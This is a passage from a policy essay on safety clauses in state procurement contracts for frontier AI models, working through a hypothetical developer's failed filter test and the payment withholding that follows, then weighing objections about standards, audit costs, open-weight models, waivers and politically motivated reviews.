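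The state sends a notice on May 1 citing the failed test and the unreported change as breaches. The developer replies that the test is out of date because attackers could find similar code online. The developer may be right, but it agreed to the test when it signed. It can ask for a different test at the next yearly update.

By May 31 the developer has not fixed the filter, so the state withholds $100,000 from its June payment. On June 30, the state stops new orders, and an agency that had planned to give the model to 5,000 more employees has to wait. The state withholds another $100,000 in July. In the middle of the month, the developer installs a better filter, and the model now helps with only three of the 100 tasks. The state releases the $200,000 and allows new orders. If the developer had refused to act, the state could have ended the contract on August 29.

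The cloud company lost the use of the money because of something the developer did. It would want its own contract to require the developer to cover such losses, which would put pressure on the developer, the company able to fix the filter.

A developer with billions in revenue would hardly notice $200,000. But if 20 states had the same contract, a single test result could lead all of them to withhold payment, a total of $2 million a month. The developer would also know that 20 governments had read the auditor's report. The states therefore have good reason to use the same clause and tests.

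The auditor could still miss problems, since the state's test would not have detected a filter loosened only for private customers. The clause also requires incident reports about unreleased models, but that requirement would be hard to enforce unless an employee or outsider spoke up.

### Objections to a safety condition

Experts have not agreed on what makes a frontier model safe enough. Tomei and colleagues accept that procurement standards for AI will need widely applicable measures of safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers even the federal government's current standards unclear, and complained that the Trump administration was regularly preventing model releases on "unspecified criteria". But a contract can work before everyone agrees on a standard, as long as both parties can read the terms before they sign. If the tests in Schedule A prove too easy, the state can ask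 for harder ones at the next update, but the developer could refuse, and the state might then have to wait for a new contract. Short contracts would therefore be safer than the decade-long ones some states have signed.

Audits are harder on small firms. Desai warns that an assurance process too expensive for them would leave gaps in the market, and Tomei and colleagues note that the cost of meeting defense standards already keeps some competitors out. The clause could require audits only for developers above Carson's thresholds. A ten-person company that builds a permit chatbot on a large developer's model would attach that developer's signed agreement and would not need its own audit. A buyer could ask developers below the thresholds for test results without an audit, but would then be relying on their word.

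Safety conditions are harder to apply to publishers of open models, who have little reason to sign anything. The buyer could instead let the company that runs the model arrange the tests. The buyer wouldn't need to check how the publisher protects the weights, since anyone can download them.

A strict condition could also keep the government from buying the best models. That would hurt safety if, for example, an agency needed the most capable model to find flaws in its computer systems before attackers did. The clause would need a waiver for such cases. Waivers can spread, as San Francisco's did, so each one should expire within a few months and come with published reasons. The agency should also keep a second supplier ready, or the developer won't believe its threat to end the contract.

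The most serious objection is that officials could use a safety review to punish a developer they dislike. Carson anticipated this in May, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were already in a legal fight. He proposed that an agency's reviewers step aside if the agency was suing the developer or had a contract dispute with it. He also wanted the government to publish its methods and findings, except for trade secrets and dangerous details, and let congressional auditors examine the program. In a coalition letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published in September, advocates were still asking the White House to release its framework for reviewing frontier models.

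These protections would make an unfair decision easier to spot and challenge. However, Carson's recusal rule would have done little to help Anthropic. It would have kept Pentagon officials off a review panel, but Trump's ban on the company's products didn't come from a panel.
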